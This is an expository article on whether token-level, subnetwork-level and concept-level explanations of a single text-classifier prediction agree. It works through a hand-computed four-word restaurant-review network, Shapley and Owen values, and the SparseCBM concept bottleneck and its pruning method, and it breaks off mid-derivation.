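# Consistency of token, subnetwork and concept explanations of a single neural network prediction

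## One prediction and the three levels at which it is explained

A text classifier is a model that takes a passage of text and assigns it one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, or factual claims as supported or refuted. Most text classifiers today are neural networks. The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layers of simple arithmetic turn the tokens into long lists of numbers, and a last step turns those numbers into a raw score for each label, called a logit. With two labels, a single logit is enough, and the label is "positive" if the logit is above zero and "negative" if it is below. A standard formula converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 1.0 corresponds to about 73 per cent.

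Anyone with access to the network can inspect this arithmetic, but it involves millions or billions of weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies values as they pass from one layer to the next), and a person can't understand the prediction by reading them. Researchers therefore summarise the computation at three levels. Some methods score the tokens that drove the decision, some identify the internal parts that computed it, and some describe it through concepts, which are human-named properties of the text such as food quality. Researchers have often studied these levels separately. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the communities studying inputs and internal components use much the same techniques under different names. Because all three levels describe the same computation,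 it should be possible to join them into one path that runs from the tokens through the internal parts and the concepts to the label.

Such a path explains one prediction, not the whole model. Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a decision tree, a classifier made of branching tests. A person can understand a small tree as a whole, which gives a global explanation of every prediction it makes. A large tree is too big to understand this way, but each prediction still follows a single route from the root to a leaf, and the tests along that route explain it locally. A neural network has no ready-made route. Every input passes through the same weights, so someone has to work out which weights mattered for a given prediction.

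### A four-word review

A made-up network, small enough to compute by hand, shows what each level of explanation contains. The review has four tokens: pasta, superb, waiter, rude. Each token has the input value 1 when it is present, and a baseline of 0 stands for its absence. The network has three hidden units, a unit being a single internal element such as a neuron. (In a real language model it could also be an attention head, a component that carries information from one token position to another.) The units feed two concepts, Food and Service, and the concepts feed the logit:

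- h1 = 0.5 pasta + 0.5 superb = 1.0
- h2 = superb = 1.0
- h3 = −0.5 waiter − 2 rude = −2.5
- Food = h1 + h2 = 2.0
- Service = 0.5 h2 + h3 = −2.0
- Logit = Food + 0.5 Service = 1.0

The logit is 1.0, which is above zero, so the network labels the review positive despite the rude waiter. If all four tokens were absent, the logit would be 0, so an explanation at any level must account for the full 1.0.

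### Tokens

An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of the input or network contributed to one output. Zhang and colleagues define it for both input features and internal components, using a function that assigns each part a score for a given output. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the attributions as a list of real numbers, one for each input token.

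These numbers are easy to find in the small network by setting one token to its baseline and reading off the change in the logit. Without "pasta", h1, Food and the logit each fall by 0.5, so "pasta" contributes 0.5. Without "rude", h3 and Service each rise by 2 and the logit rises by half as much, so "rude" contributes −1.0. The same procedure gives −0.25 for "waiter". "Superb" has the largest contribution, 1.75. Without it, the logit drops from 1.0 to −0.75 and the label flips to negative.

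Because real networks are not linear, there are many methods for scoring tokens, and Sun lists several families. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens, much as above. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a token. Local surrogate methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and Shapley methods average a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens. All of them return one number per token, so they cannot represent the effects of combinations. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, but a score for either one alone cannot record that match.

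A larger omission is that a score of 1.75 for "superb" does not show whether the network treated the word as praise for the food, as praise for the staff, or as a generally cheerful word. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that an attribution map for an image shows where the important features are but not what they represent. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example in which a viewer who has only the map of important regions cannot explain why the picture would be classified as either a dog or a musical instrument, because the map does not show how the network used those regions.

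### Units and subnetworks

Another approach is to look inside the network, where the missing step happened. The small network's unit attributions follow from its weights. Unit h1 has the value 1.0 and reaches the logit only through Food, at full weight, so it contributes 1.0. Unit h3 reaches the logit only through Service, at half weight, and contributes −1.25. Unit h2 reaches the logit through both, contributing 1.0 through Food and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through Service, for a total of 1.25.

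Scores for single units become unwieldy when there are thousands of them, and much research works with groups instead. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, defines a subnetwork as any subset of a model's weights or neurons. It uses "circuit" only for a portion of the model that performs some high-level function. Researchers usually specify a subnetwork with a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight or unit. Multiplying the network by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the parts marked 1 and switches off the parts marked 0. The mask over (h1, h2, h3) is (1, 1, 0) for the units that feed Food and (0, 1, 1) for the units that feed Service.

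In a large network nobody knows the right mask in advance, so researchers find it by training. They freeze the weights, choose a target task, and adjust only the mask until the parts it keeps can do the task. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) gives every weight its own probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At the end of training, weights whose probability exceeds one half get a 1 in the mask and the rest get a 0. Lepori and colleagues typically add a penalty on the size of the mask, so that it discards what the task does not need. They illustrate the result with a small two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on both addition and multiplication. Each task gets its own mask, and the two resulting subnetworks overlap almost entirely in one block of the first layer and hardly at all in the corresponding block of the second.

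The names "addition" and "multiplication" came from the researchers, who chose the tasks, and not from the masks. Someone could find that h3 in the small network contributed −1.25 and that switching it off would raise the logit to 2.25, and still not know that h3 has to do with service. Attaching a meaning is a separate step, and it can go wrong. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for doing this after training. In one of them, probing, a researcher trains a second classifier to detect a concept in a layer's activations (the values that the layer computes for a given input). A probe may succeed by picking up a correlation between activations and concept that the original network doesn't use.

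A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few active "features" from a large pool. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses this method on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The parts that need names are then the features, which are often easier to describe than neurons. However, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that a good description of a feature does not establish that the model uses that feature to compute its answer.

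### Concepts

A designer can also name the concepts before training. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues developed on images in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model, g, maps the input x to a short list of predicted concepts, and another part, f, maps those predictions to the label. The model's output, f(g(x)), therefore depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. As Koh and colleagues point out, the idea of predicting named attributes first is older. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used it in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

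Koh and colleagues added a simple recipe for modern networks. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and added a training penalty that pulls each neuron's output towards the human annotation of its concept. They tested this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. When they trained concepts and label together, the model graded the x-rays slightly better than an ordinary network did (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). It did somewhat worse on the birds, misclassifying 19.9 per cent of the photographs against the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent.

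A bottleneck computes the label entirely from the predicted concepts, so a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the correction carries through to the grade. If a network predicted concepts on one branch and the label on another, its concept scores might be excellent, but changing a concept would not change the label. Koh and colleagues add that the correction applies to the model's predicted concept and not to the patient's knee. Swelling, for example, may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

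In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied the design to language models already trained on large bodies of text. Shrinking a layer of such a model to a handful of neurons would damage its representation of the text, so they left the model intact and added a small layer after it. The computation runs from text to representation to concepts to label, written x → z → c → y. Their restaurant reviews are labelled for concepts such as Food, Ambiance and Service, each marked positive, negative or unknown. On these reviews, accuracy fell only slightly for the stronger models. RoBERTa, a widely used language model, reached 71.0 per cent on the label with the bottleneck and 71.4 per cent without it, and got 96.1 per cent of the concept labels right.

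At the concept level, Tan and colleagues measure a concept's contribution as its activation times its weight in the label predictor, which works because the last step from concepts to label is linear. In the small network, Food contributes 2.0 × 1 = 2.0 and Service contributes −2.0 × 0.5 = −1.0. The weight of 0.5 on Service is global, since it is the same for every review, while the contribution of −1.0 is local to this review.

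Concept scores are the easiest of the three kinds of explanation to read, but they don't show what in the input produced them. A Service score of −2.0 could come from "rude", from "waiter", or from something unrelated to service. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) address this gap with SparseCBM, a concept bottleneck with a separate subnetwork for each concept. In *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention*, they object that in earlier bottleneck models the reasoning between raw input and concepts "remains unclear". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) supports this concern, reporting bottleneck concepts that did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

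### The three rows side by side

| Level | Contributions to the logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | pasta 0.5, superb 1.75, waiter −0.25, rude −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Units | h1 1.0, h2 1.25, h3 −1.25 | 1.0 |
| Concepts | Food 2.0, Service −1.0 | 1.0 |

Each row correctly divides up the same 1.0, but a reader who had only the rows would probably relate them incorrectly. The natural guess is that "pasta" and "superb" make up Food, while "waiter" and "rude" make up Service. Food would then contribute 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 and Service −1.25, and neither figure matches the concept row.

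The discrepancy of 0.25 comes from h2, which responds to "superb" and feeds both concepts. The word therefore reaches the logit by three routes, contributing 0.5 through h1 and Food, 1.0 through h2 and Food, and 0.25 through h2 and Service. Although "superb" describes the pasta, it raises the Service score from −2.5 to −2.0, exactly offsetting the effect of "waiter" on that score. Finding this requires the connections between the levels, because no single row shows it and the totals agree exactly.

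### Faithfulness

The mistaken guess looked like the more sensible of the two explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An account in which Service rests on "waiter" and "rude" alone is highly plausible but, for this network, slightly unfaithful. Human judges would prefer it, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs the same testing as an explanation produced after the fact. This applies to bottleneck models too.

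Every explanation simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find inputs on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how far an explanation can be relied on for a given model, task or input.

The degree is easy to establish for the four-word review, because the explanation can be compared with the six equations. Nobody has a readable account of the true process in a real network, so researchers use indirect tests. Sun explains that the common tests for token scores are to remove the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), and to keep only those tokens and see whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). But a review without its key words may look unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in confidence may be due as much to the strangeness of the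 text as to the importance of the missing words.

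## What it means for explanations at different levels to be consistent

Grouping the token scores of the four-word review by topic gives 2.25 for food and −1.25 for service, whereas the concept scores are 2.0 and −1.0. Both pairs sum to 1.0, so the two explanations are consistent for someone who cares only about totals, but not for someone who wants to know which words made up the Service score.

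### Additive, interventional and semantic consistency

Explanations are additively consistent if the scores at every level sum to the same total and each higher-level score equals the sum of the contributions that reach it from below. Let t(i) be token i's contribution to the logit, c(k) concept k's contribution, and r(i,k) the part of token i's contribution that passes through concept k. Then r(i,k) must sum to t(i) across the concepts for each token, and to c(k) across the tokens for each concept. The topic grouping has the correct total but violates the condition on concepts, because it assigns the whole 1.75 for "superb" to Food.

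Interventional consistency concerns what happens when someone changes part of the computation. An explanation has it if changing a part at one level changes the other levels as the explanation predicts. If "superb" contributes 0.25 through Service, then deleting the word should lower Service's contribution from −1.0 to −1.25, and it does. (The theory of causal abstraction gives a formal account of when a simpler model matches a network under such changes.)

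An explanation can satisfy every additive condition and still fail this test. The table below sets the network's real shares beside an invented set.

| Token | Real share via Food | Real share via Service | Invented share via Food | Invented share via Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| superb | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| waiter | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| rude | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
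| Sum | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The invented shares give every token its correct contribution and every concept its correct score. They also imply that "waiter" lowers Food and does not affect Service, so deleting "waiter" should raise Food's contribution to 2.25 and leave Service's at −1.0. In the network, deleting it leaves Food at 2.0 and raises Service to −0.75. The logit rises to 1.25 either way, so a test that measured only the logit would miss the error.

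The opposite failure occurs in nonlinear networks. Suppose another classifier has a single concept, Food, which equals 1 if a review contains "superb", "delicious" or both, and 0 otherwise, and that its logit equals Food. For a review with both words, a correct account is that deleting either word alone changes nothing and deleting both lowers the logit to 0. This account predicts the result of every deletion, but each word individually contributes 0 while Food contributes 1, so the word scores do not sum to the concept score.

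Semantic consistency requires a concept's score to depend on the input parts and internal parts that its name implies. The correct path for the four-word review fails this test, although it passes the other two, because "superb" describes the pasta and yet changes the Service score. Whoever applies the test has to judge what "Service" ought to depend on, since this can't be calculated. A better explanation can fix an additive or interventional inconsistency, but when a faithful path is semantically inconsistent, the fault lies in the network or in the concept's name. Reporting the tidier topic grouping instead would hide that fault.

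Matching totals are the weakest evidence of consistency, because any list of scores whose sum is not zero can be rescaled to give the required total. For example, if the four tokens are numbered in alphabetical order (pasta 1, rude 2, superb 3, waiter 4) and each number is divided by ten, the scores sum to 1.0, but "rude" counts in favour of the restaurant.

### Groups of words and the Owen value

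Game theorists studied a version of the additive problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They asked how to divide a payoff among players who belong to groups, so that the shares of each group's members add up to the group's share. For text, the tokens are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present.

The usual starting point is the Shapley value. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty review one at a time and recording how much each changes the output on its arrival. The Shapley value of a token is its average change over every possible order. For token i in a set N of n tokens, the formula is

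φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of other tokens and s is the size of S. The values always sum to v(N) − v(∅), the full output minus the output for an empty review.

The simplest way to score a phrase is to add up its words' Shapley values. Another is to treat each phrase as a single player, present or absent as a whole, and compute the phrases' Shapley values in what game theorists call the quotient game. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that the two scores generally differ. They are equal when the phrases are statistically independent and the model adds up a separate term for each phrase.

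A phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains at least two words of praise and 0 otherwise, and a review has three: "warm" and "friendly", which form one phrase, and "delicious". If the words are added in random order, the second always changes the output from 0 to 1. Each word is equally likely to be second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the phrase's words total 2/3. In the quotient game, which treats the phrase as a single player, the phrase is enough to produce an output of 1 and adding "delicious" never changes the output, so the phrase scores 1 and "delicious" scores 0.

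The Owen value (1977) removes this mismatch. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it is calculated like the Shapley value, but using only the orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. Four of the six orders remain, since "delicious" cannot come between "warm" and "friendly". Averaging over those four gives "warm" and "friendly" 1/2 each and "delicious" 0. The values of "warm" and "friendly" now sum to the phrase's score of 1. This is the quotient game property, which means that the members' values sum to the value their group receives in the game between groups.

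The full formula for token i, in a group of size g among m groups, is

Ow(i) = Σ Σ [r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] · [t!(g − t − 1)!/g!] · [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)].

The outer sum runs over every selection of r other groups, and Q is the set of all their members. The inner sum runs over every set T of t fellow members of i's group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices for explainable AI, describes this as other groups joining "all or nothing" while members of the token's own group join one by one. The Owen value reduces to the Shapley value if every token is its own group or all tokens form one group.

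Game theorists justify the rule by the conditions it satisfies. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists symmetry between groups among them, meaning that two groups that are interchangeable in the quotient game receive the same payoff. The Owen value has both additive consistency and a principled basis, which the alphabetical scores lack. But someone still has to choose the groups, and a different choice gives the individual words different scores.

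### Estimating sentence and word scores together

Computing such values exactly requires the model's output for a very large number of word combinations. In *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024, presented at IJCAI 2025), Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues estimate scores at two levels from a limited number of queries. In a product review, the high-level parts are sentences and the low-level parts are words.

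They begin with two local surrogates, both linear. One has a coefficient α(j) for each sentence j, and the other has a coefficient β(j,d) for each word d in that sentence. To fit them, the method blanks out random sentences in one set of queries and random words in another, records the classifier's outputs, and finds the coefficients that best reproduce them. The coefficients are the attributions. The consistency constraint is

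α(j) = Σ β(j,d), summed over the words d of sentence j.

Surrogates fitted separately usually violate the constraint. Yoshikawa and colleagues say this happens because both sets of estimates are noisy when there are few queries, and because a classifier may respond differently to a missing sentence than to scattered missing words. Their method therefore minimises the two fitting errors together, subject to the constraint. The algorithm updates the sentence scores, then the word scores, then a set of multipliers that penalise any remaining gap, and repeats until the changes and the gap are negligible.

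The image experiment used a task with known answers. Given a bag of three to five photographs, a classifier (94.5 per cent accurate) detected whether any of them contained a cat. The photographs were the high-level parts, and regions within them were the low-level parts. With 50 region-level queries, the joint method located the cat regions about as well as the next-best methods did with 150. In one example, both the joint method and separate fitting gave the cat photograph by far the highest score (0.89 and 0.91), but separate fitting also gave high scores to regions in photographs without a cat.

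For text, Yoshikawa and colleagues used 1,000 Amazon reviews and a version of the language model BERT that classified their sentiment with 94.7 per cent accuracy. The true word scores for such a model are unknown, so they used a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness. The joint method's word scores did best at every number of queries. Its sentence scores were equal to or worse than those of another method, MILLI, below 200 word-level queries, and better from 200 onwards.

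One example is a negative review that begins "do not buy this product" and then complains about breakage and labelling. A bottom-up method, which estimates word scores first and sums them to score the sentences, took all five of its top words from the second sentence, including "and", "is" and "it". The joint method also used sentence-level queries, which gave evidence that the first sentence mattered, and three of its top five words were "not", "buy" and "this".

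Word scores can satisfy the constraint and still be mostly noise, as two baselines in these experiments show. Both baselines scored each sentence first, drew its word scores at random around the sentence's score, and then reset one randomly chosen word's score to make the sum come out right. For a ten-word sentence with a score of 0.5, nine words would get about 0.5 each and the tenth about −4. These baselines have a consistency error of exactly zero by construction, while the joint method's error was only close to zero.

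Requiring the sums to match can also worsen the fit to the sampled queries, and can never improve it, because each separate fit already minimises its own half of the error. Yoshikawa and colleagues state a theorem that the constrained solution has a strictly lower combined error than two separate fits that violate the constraint, but this cannot be right as stated. The gain in the experiments comes from sharing information between two noisy estimates. The constraint follows from the linearity of the surrogates, and where words interact strongly, as in the three-words-of-praise case, the effect of a whole sentence may really differ from the summed effects of its words.

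### Why internal parts are harder to link than groups of words

Anyone can see which words belong to a sentence, each word belongs to only one sentence, and deleting a sentence means deleting all its words. Yoshikawa and colleagues can therefore write the links between words and sentences as a fixed table of zeros and ones before they query the model.

Units do not consist of tokens. Both h1 and h2 respond to "superb", and no deletion of tokens can switch off h2 while leaving h1 at 1.0. To find out what h2 does, a researcher has to change h2 inside the network, which is a different experiment from editing the review. Treating tokens and units as players in the same game would also count some effects twice, because removing "superb" already removes everything that h2 would pass on.

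Groups of units also overlap, while the Owen value requires every player to belong to exactly one group. The Food and Service subnetworks share h2, and adding up the unit contributions gives 1.0 + 1.25 = 2.25 for Food and 1.25 − 1.25 = 0 for Service. These sum to 2.25 instead of 1.0 because h2 is counted twice. The Winter value extends the Owen value to deeper hierarchies and could handle words within phrases within sentences, but it requires each level to nest inside the next, and the subnetworks of a real model may not.

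The remedy in the small network is to split h2's contribution between the two concepts, using the network's weights and not the review. In a nonlinear network the split may change from one review to the next, and several rules for making it may be defensible. (Conservation rules, which pass a score back through the layers without changing its total, are one family.)

### Other meanings of the word

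Much of the literature uses "consistency" for relations within a single level, such as agreement between attribution methods. Different methods often give different scores to the tokens of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Take the classifier that needs only one of "superb" and "delicious". Deleting each word on its own from the full review gives both words a score of 0, and adding each on its own to an empty review gives both a score of 1. The Shapley value averages the two and gives both 0.5. All three calculations are correct. Agreement would not prove much either, since two methods may share a flaw. A path should therefore use the same method throughout. If the token scores come from deletion and the concept scores from Shapley values, a mismatch may reflect only the change of method.

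Another property is stability under small input changes. If a reviewer writes "excellent" instead of "superb" and the prediction barely changes, a stable explanation barely changes either. But a method that gave every token a score of 0.25 in every four-word review would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. A network may also use a different set of units when one word changes, in which case a correct path should change too.

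A third usage compares explanations across models. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) split an image dataset into several parts and trained several networks, each with a different part left out. They compared the networks' explanations of the same image. Two networks' explanations should be similar if both classify the image correctly and different if only one does, because the same evidence should not support contradictory answers. Their measure of consistency, ReCo, finds the distance between explanations that best separates these two cases. Networks whose output can change only gradually with the input scored better on ReCo than ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

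Fel and colleagues asked whether a training procedure leads to trustworthy explanations, which differs from asking whether one path is correct. Two trained copies of a restaurant classifier might spread the concept Service over different units, and each could still have a path whose tokens, units and concepts are fully consistent with one another.

### Whether the levels should constrain one another

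The case for comparing levels comes partly from neuroscience. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that many studies of neural networks find a component that affects the output without working out what operation it performs. It cites work on factual recall in a GPT model, in which researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as expected. The paper suggests that a step-by-step account of the computation might have assigned those layers a more accurate role. It compares this to research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech but understood what each region did only after they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation.

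On this view, findings at one level limit what can be true at another. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes a similar position, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Each level adds something the others lack, and the connections between levels impose constraints that are hard to see from any one of them. Tokens, units and concepts do not match Marr's three levels exactly, since tokens are the input, so the argument applies only by analogy. It is stronger for a network than for a brain in one respect, because the weights are available and anyone can check a claimed connection against them.

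In the four-word review, the gap between 2.25 and 2.0 proves that something in the combined account is wrong, and investigating it leads to h2. But the gap alone does not show where the error lies. The token and concept scores were both right. The mistake was the assumption, which no row of scores contains, that words about food contribute only to Food. Comparing levels therefore tests the lower scores, the higher scores and the links between them together.

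The main objection is that explanations may differ because they answer different questions. Vilas and colleagues themselves note that an explanation can be complete at one level while ignoring details at another. For example, people have used large modules to explain how language models retrieve facts, without mentioning neurons. Leaving out the neurons does not contradict an account that includes them.

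Numerical scores can also differ without either being wrong. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, distinguish two ways of defining v(S), the output when only some inputs are known. The marginal version fills in the missing inputs from other examples, regardless of the known ones, and explains how the model uses its inputs. The conditional version fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, so it explains the prediction taking into account how inputs occur together in the data. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues work in consumer finance, where American lenders must give reasons for declining an application, and they chose the marginal version because regulators want to know how the model itself works.

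Suppose that "foie" and "gras" always occur together, that a tenth of all reviews contain them, and that a classifier outputs 1 when it sees "gras" and ignores "foie". For a review with both words, the output exceeds the average by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The marginal Shapley values are 0 for "foie" and 0.9 for "gras". The conditional values are 0.45 each, because the presence of either word implies the presence of the other. Both answers are correct, and they agree once the two words form a single group, which scores 0.9 either way. More generally, *Stability theory* proves that the marginal and conditional values in the quotient game coincide whenever the groups are statistically independent of one another.

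Additive consistency also depends on the scale. When contributions in the small example are measured in probability instead of logits, they sum to about 0.32 for deleting the four tokens one at a time and about 0.31 for switching off the two concepts one at a time. The difference between the review's probability and that of an empty review is 0.23. The sums no longer match because the function that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

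The objection is a good reason not to require equal numbers from explanations that use different outputs, baselines or ways of removing a part. It is much weaker when those are the same at every level, as they are in the four-word review. It also fails against interventional consistency, where two explanations predict different results for the same experiment. When "superb" is removed from the review, Service's contribution either falls to −1.25 or stays at −1.0, so both predictions cannot be true even if the explanations answer different questions.

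## How SparseCBM gives each concept its own subnetwork

In the four-word review, six equations show which units feed which concept, but a trained language model comes with no such list. SparseCBM, which Tan and colleagues released in December 2023 and presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024, aims to provide one by dividing the language model into one subnetwork per concept. The idea is that deciding whether a review praises the food is a small classification task, which should not need all of a network's millions or billions of weights. For each concept, the method removes the weights that aren't needed to predict it, and the remaining weights form that concept's subnetwork.

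### The joint loss and its split

SparseCBM keeps the design of the earlier bottleneck for language models, x → z → c → y. The language model, or backbone, computes the representation z. A linear layer followed by a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns z into concept activations c, and a second linear layer uses them to predict the label y.

Training adjusts all three parts to minimise a joint loss, which has one term for the label and one for the concepts:

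L = CE(label) + γ · CE(concepts).

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct label and 0.6 to the correct value of its only concept, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.51. With γ at its default value of 5, the joint loss is about 2.8, and most of it comes from the concept term. Tan and colleagues tried values of γ from 1 to 10 and report that the results are sensitive to the choice. They also considered training the concept and label parts separately, but joint training performed better.

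The next step splits the joint loss into one term per concept:

L = Σ [CE(label predicted from concept k) + γ · CE(concept k)], summed over the K concepts.

Splitting the loss is harmless for the concept part, because the total concept error is just the sum of the errors on Food, Service and the other concepts. But the label part of the split loss, as written, scores each concept on how well it predicts the label by itself, whereas the finished model adds up all the concepts before predicting the label.

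For the four-word review, the joint logit of 1.0 gives "positive" a probability of 0.73, so the label loss is 0.31. If each concept has to predict the label alone, Food's contribution of 2.0 gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 and Service's −1.0 gives it 0.27. Their losses are 0.13 and 1.31, which add up to 1.44. Training on the split loss would also push Service's contribution upwards about 2.7 times as hard, because the strength of the push equals the probability not given to the correct label, which is 0.73 for Service alone and 0.27 for the joint prediction. This is the wrong direction for Service, because the waiter was rude. The concept term, with its weight of 5, works against this push. Tan and colleagues present the split as a decomposition of the joint loss and do not discuss the change.

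### One mask per concept

Let θ* be the list of all the backbone's trained weights. Each concept k gets its own mask M(k) over these weights, and M(k) ⊙ θ* stands for the masked weights that form its subnetwork. SparseCBM then predicts

ŷ = Σ φ(k) · σ(ψ(k) · f(x; M(k) ⊙ θ*)), summed over the K concepts.

Here f(x; M(k) ⊙ θ*) is the list of numbers that the masked backbone computes for the text x, ψ(k) holds concept k's weights in the first linear layer, σ is the sigmoid, and φ(k) is the concept's weight in the label predictor. To find Food's contribution, one switches off every weight outside the Food mask, runs the review through what is left, applies Food's part of the linear layer and the sigmoid, and multiplies the result by Food's label weight. Doing the same for the other concepts and adding up the results gives the label score. (With more than two labels, φ(k) holds one weight per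 label.)

An ordinary bottleneck runs the text through the backbone once and computes every concept from the same z, so every weight in the backbone may affect every concept. In SparseCBM each concept has its own z. The formula therefore requires one pass through the backbone per concept, but it definitely links each concept to particular weights, since the Food activation cannot depend on any weight that the Food mask removes.

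The link holds for SparseCBM, a new classifier, but not for the network it came from. Even if the Food mask leaves out a weight, the original network may have used that weight to rate the food.

### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest form of pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Because all the concepts start from the same trained backbone, this would remove the same weights for Food as for Service, and every concept would get the same mask. SparseCBM therefore has to estimate how much removing a weight would raise the loss for each concept separately.

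Removing millions of weights one at a time and measuring the loss each time would take far too long. Tan and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each removal, using a method that Kurtic, Campos and colleagues developed in *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) to make language models smaller and faster. The method scales up a procedure that Babak Hassibi and David Stork published in 1992.

Let Δ be the list of changes that pruning makes to the weights. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near θ* from its slope and its curvature there:

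L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + Δᵀ∇L(θ*) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each weight. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves as a single weight moves, and its other entries measure how the effect of moving one weight depends on another. Training ends near a minimum, where the slopes are about zero, so the middle term drops out and the rise in loss is approximately

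½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Dropping the slope is standard for a network trained on one task, but it is less secure here because the minimum of a sum of losses need not be the minimum of each loss. If Food's loss were (θ − 1)² and Service's were (θ + 1)², their sum would be lowest at θ = 0, where the two slopes are −2 and 2. Expanding the total loss would avoid the problem, but then every concept would have the same Hessian and the same mask. How much this matters depends on how well one network can fit all the concepts at once. In a large network trained on little data, every slope may be close to zero. Tan and colleagues cite common practice to justify dropping the slope and do not report checking that assumption.

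To prune weight b is to require that its change equal −θ(b), which sets it to zero. The other weights may move to compensate. The problem is then to find the changes that raise the loss least while meeting this requirement. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement, and e(b) for a list with 1 in position b and 0 elsewhere, the solution satisfies

HΔ + λe(b) = 0, and so Δ = −λH⁻¹e(b).

The change in weight b itself is therefore −λ[H⁻¹](b,b), where [H⁻¹](b,b) is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. Setting this equal to −θ(b) gives λ = θ(b)/[H⁻¹](b,b). Putting the solution back into ½ ΔᵀHΔ gives the smallest achievable rise in loss, which serves as the weight's importance score:

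ρ(b) = θ(b)² / (2[H⁻¹](b,b)).

The method ranks the weights by this score and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Kurtic and colleagues derive a more general formula for removing a block of weights together, which reduces to this one when the block contains a single weight.

An example with two weights shows how one backbone can yield different masks. Suppose the weights are 1.0 and 0.5 and do not interact, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero. Each diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian is then 1 divided by the curvature for that weight.

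| Weight | Curvature for Food | Score for Food | Curvature for Service | Score for Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.125 |

For Food, the smaller weight scores 0.5² / (2 × 0.1) = 1.25 and the larger one 0.5, so the method removes the larger weight. For Service, the order reverses, so the method removes the smaller weight. The masks are (0, 1) for Food and (1, 0) for Service, although both concepts started from the same two weights.

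### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. The encoder of BERT has about 85 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 7 quadrillion entries. Tan and colleagues, like Kurtic and colleagues, replace it with an approximation called the empirical Fisher matrix:

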